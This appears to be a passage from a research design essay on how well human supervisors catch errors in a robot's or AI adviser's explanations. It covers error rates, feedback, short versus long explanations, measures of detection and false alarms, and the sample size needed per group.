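Players may start to dispute everything if the robot is wrong too often, and they may stop looking for mistakes if it is hardly ever wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes students who searched pictures of white blood cells for cancerous ones. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them, although the researchers had told them the proportion. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

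People who supervised a real robot reacted in the opposite way. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people watched a robot arm put colored shapes into matching holes and pushed the arm to the right place when necessary. The arm was heading for a mistake in either 25% or 75% of its 64 moves.

| Share of moves heading for a mistake | Mistakes that people failed to correct | Good moves that people corrected | d′ |
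|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8% | 9.8% | 3.2 |
| 75% | 11.3% | 2.0% | 3.3 |

The two groups were about equally good at telling mistakes from good moves, but the group with the worse robot intervened less readily. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue may also have contributed, since the worse robot needed three times as many corrections. Both groups detected mistakes well, probably because it was easy to see a red shape moving towards a blue hole.

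Since the effect could be positive or negative, the share of errors should be the same in every group. A share of 25% is a reasonable compromise, and it is below the 29% at which disputing A becomes worthwhile, so players gain nothing by objecting to every plan.

Telling participants whether the agent was right matters as much as how often it is wrong. When Jones and colleagues told students the right answer after each conversation, 67% were persuaded of a false answer by a model that had been right four times, and 21% by a model that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. The game should therefore hide the true length of each trip until the end. The results would then apply only to supervisors who don't soon find out whether the robot was right, but a later experiment could add feedback.

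Players with photographs will still notice some errors and may grow suspicious. The main comparison should therefore use the first map on which the robot is wrong, where the player is right about A and has a photograph that proves it. This map should come after six to nine maps on which the robot was right, so that the robot has a good record and players haven't yet caught it in an error.

### Whether a short or a long explanation exposes more errors

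Players might find more errors with a minimal explanation, because three statements are easier to check than ten, or with a full one, because it contains errors that the minimal one leaves out. A simple calculation suggests that both could be true. Suppose a player checks three statements at random and always recognizes a false one.

| Where the error is | Minimal, 3 statements | Full, 10 statements |
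|---|---|---|
| In one of the 3 facts that affect the route | 100% caught | 30% caught |
| In one of the 7 other facts | 0% caught | 30% caught |
| Equally likely in any of the 10 | 30% caught | 30% caught |

If people check the same amount, both explanations expose equally many errors, but the minimal one exposes those that matter for the current trip. The full explanation does better overall if its longer list makes people check more, and worse if it makes them give up. A single detection rate for all errors could hide which errors each explanation exposes. The game therefore includes one map on which the robot is wrong only about the storeroom, and then sends the robot there on a second trip.

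Evidence from other tasks doesn't clearly favor either explanation. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) reports that people shown a language model's wrong answer were more likely to answer correctly themselves when the model's answer was of medium length than when it was short or long. Three statements may therefore be too few and ten too many, so a fuller study could add a list of six. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that readers find it harder to spot a missing premise in a chain of reasoning than a contradiction or a made-up claim. Players given a minimal explanation may therefore be unlikely to ask about the storeroom on their own.

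True statements can also make people more likely to believe a false one. Mishra and colleagues showed some car buyers separate AI assessments based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. When the two assessments agreed, buyers who saw them rejected 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for those who did not, although the advice was no more reliable in these cases. A player who finds that nine statements match her photographs and map may likewise accept the tenth without checking it.

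### What to measure

A player who accepts the plan may believe that A is full of rubble. She may also know that the robot is wrong and not bother to object, or she may not have taken in what it said about A. Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking both "How long does it take to clear A according to the robot's map?" and "How long does it really take?" To answer both correctly when the robot is wrong, a player has to understand what psychologists call a first-order false belief, an ability that Besch and colleagues consider useful when a user and a robot disagree.

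People's behavior is a poor guide to what they think of an adviser. In an experiment without feedback by Jones and colleagues, students rated how often each of two models was wrong on a seven-point scale. They gave 4.0 to a model that had always been wrong and 3.0 to one that had always been right. Yet on the last question the two models persuaded them almost equally often, in 89% and 90% of cases.

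Researchers should ask both questions about several places, as Moorman and colleagues plan to ask people about each fact in a shared task. If researchers asked only about A, players would soon learn where to look.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of maps with a false statement about A on which the player disputes or corrects A |
| False-alarm rate | Share of maps with a true statement about A on which she does the same |
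| Right fact disputed | Share of all objections on wrong-agent maps that name the false fact |
| Correction true | Share of corrections that give the actual clearing time |
| Quality of the final plan | Extra minutes compared with the fastest route in the building |

For the group without explanations, a "statement" means what the robot's map shows. On the storeroom map, the same measures apply to the storeroom instead of A.

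Researchers can score answers about the disputed fact only if they know exactly where the error is. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) used solutions to school mathematics problems with a labelled error in one of four to seven steps, along with correct solutions of similar length. Researchers also need to account for guessing, because a player who picks a statement at random finds the false one a third of the time in the minimal explanation but only a tenth of the time in the full one. They can correct for this with the false-alarm rate for A, since a player who guesses at random names A just as often when the statement about it is true as when it is false.

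If π′ is the plan that the robot follows after the player's response, and t is the time spent on photographs and checks, the loss in quality is

C(π′, W) + t − C⋆(W),

where W is the correct description of the building. This measure can disagree with the detection rate. With six minutes' worth of rubble in A, a player who believes the false explanation loses nothing, while one who notices the error but tells the robot that A is clear loses two minutes.

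### How many players

Suppose 30% of one group and 50% of another would catch the error on the main map. At the usual 5% threshold, a study with an 80% chance of detecting this difference needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

players per group, or about 270 for the three groups. If the researchers want to compare every pair of groups and divide the 5% among the three comparisons, they need about 120 per group. These numbers refer to players who finish, and researchers must not exclude anyone for missing the error.

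The original game had 27 players. If all of them had seen a false explanation and none had caught the error, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 10.5%, because at that rate the probability that all 27 would miss the error is (1 − 0.105)²⁷, or about 5%. If the players had been split equally among three kinds of explanation, each kind would have had only nine players, and the true rate for any one kind could be as high as 28%.

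The main error should also appear on different maps for different players. In the analysis by Mishra and colleagues, accuracy varied widely from car to car but hardly at all from person to person. If every player encountered the main error on the same map, the result might depend on how easy that photograph was to read. With 90 players per group, each of the 20 maps could serve as the main map for four or five players in every group.

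Even this study would miss small effects. If the true detection rates were 40.0% without an explanation and 37.7% with one, as they were for the car buyers, the researchers would need about 7,000 players per group to detect the difference. With 90 per group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 14 percentage points. So even if the study found "no significant difference", explanations could still be causing players to miss, or catch, one more error in every ten.
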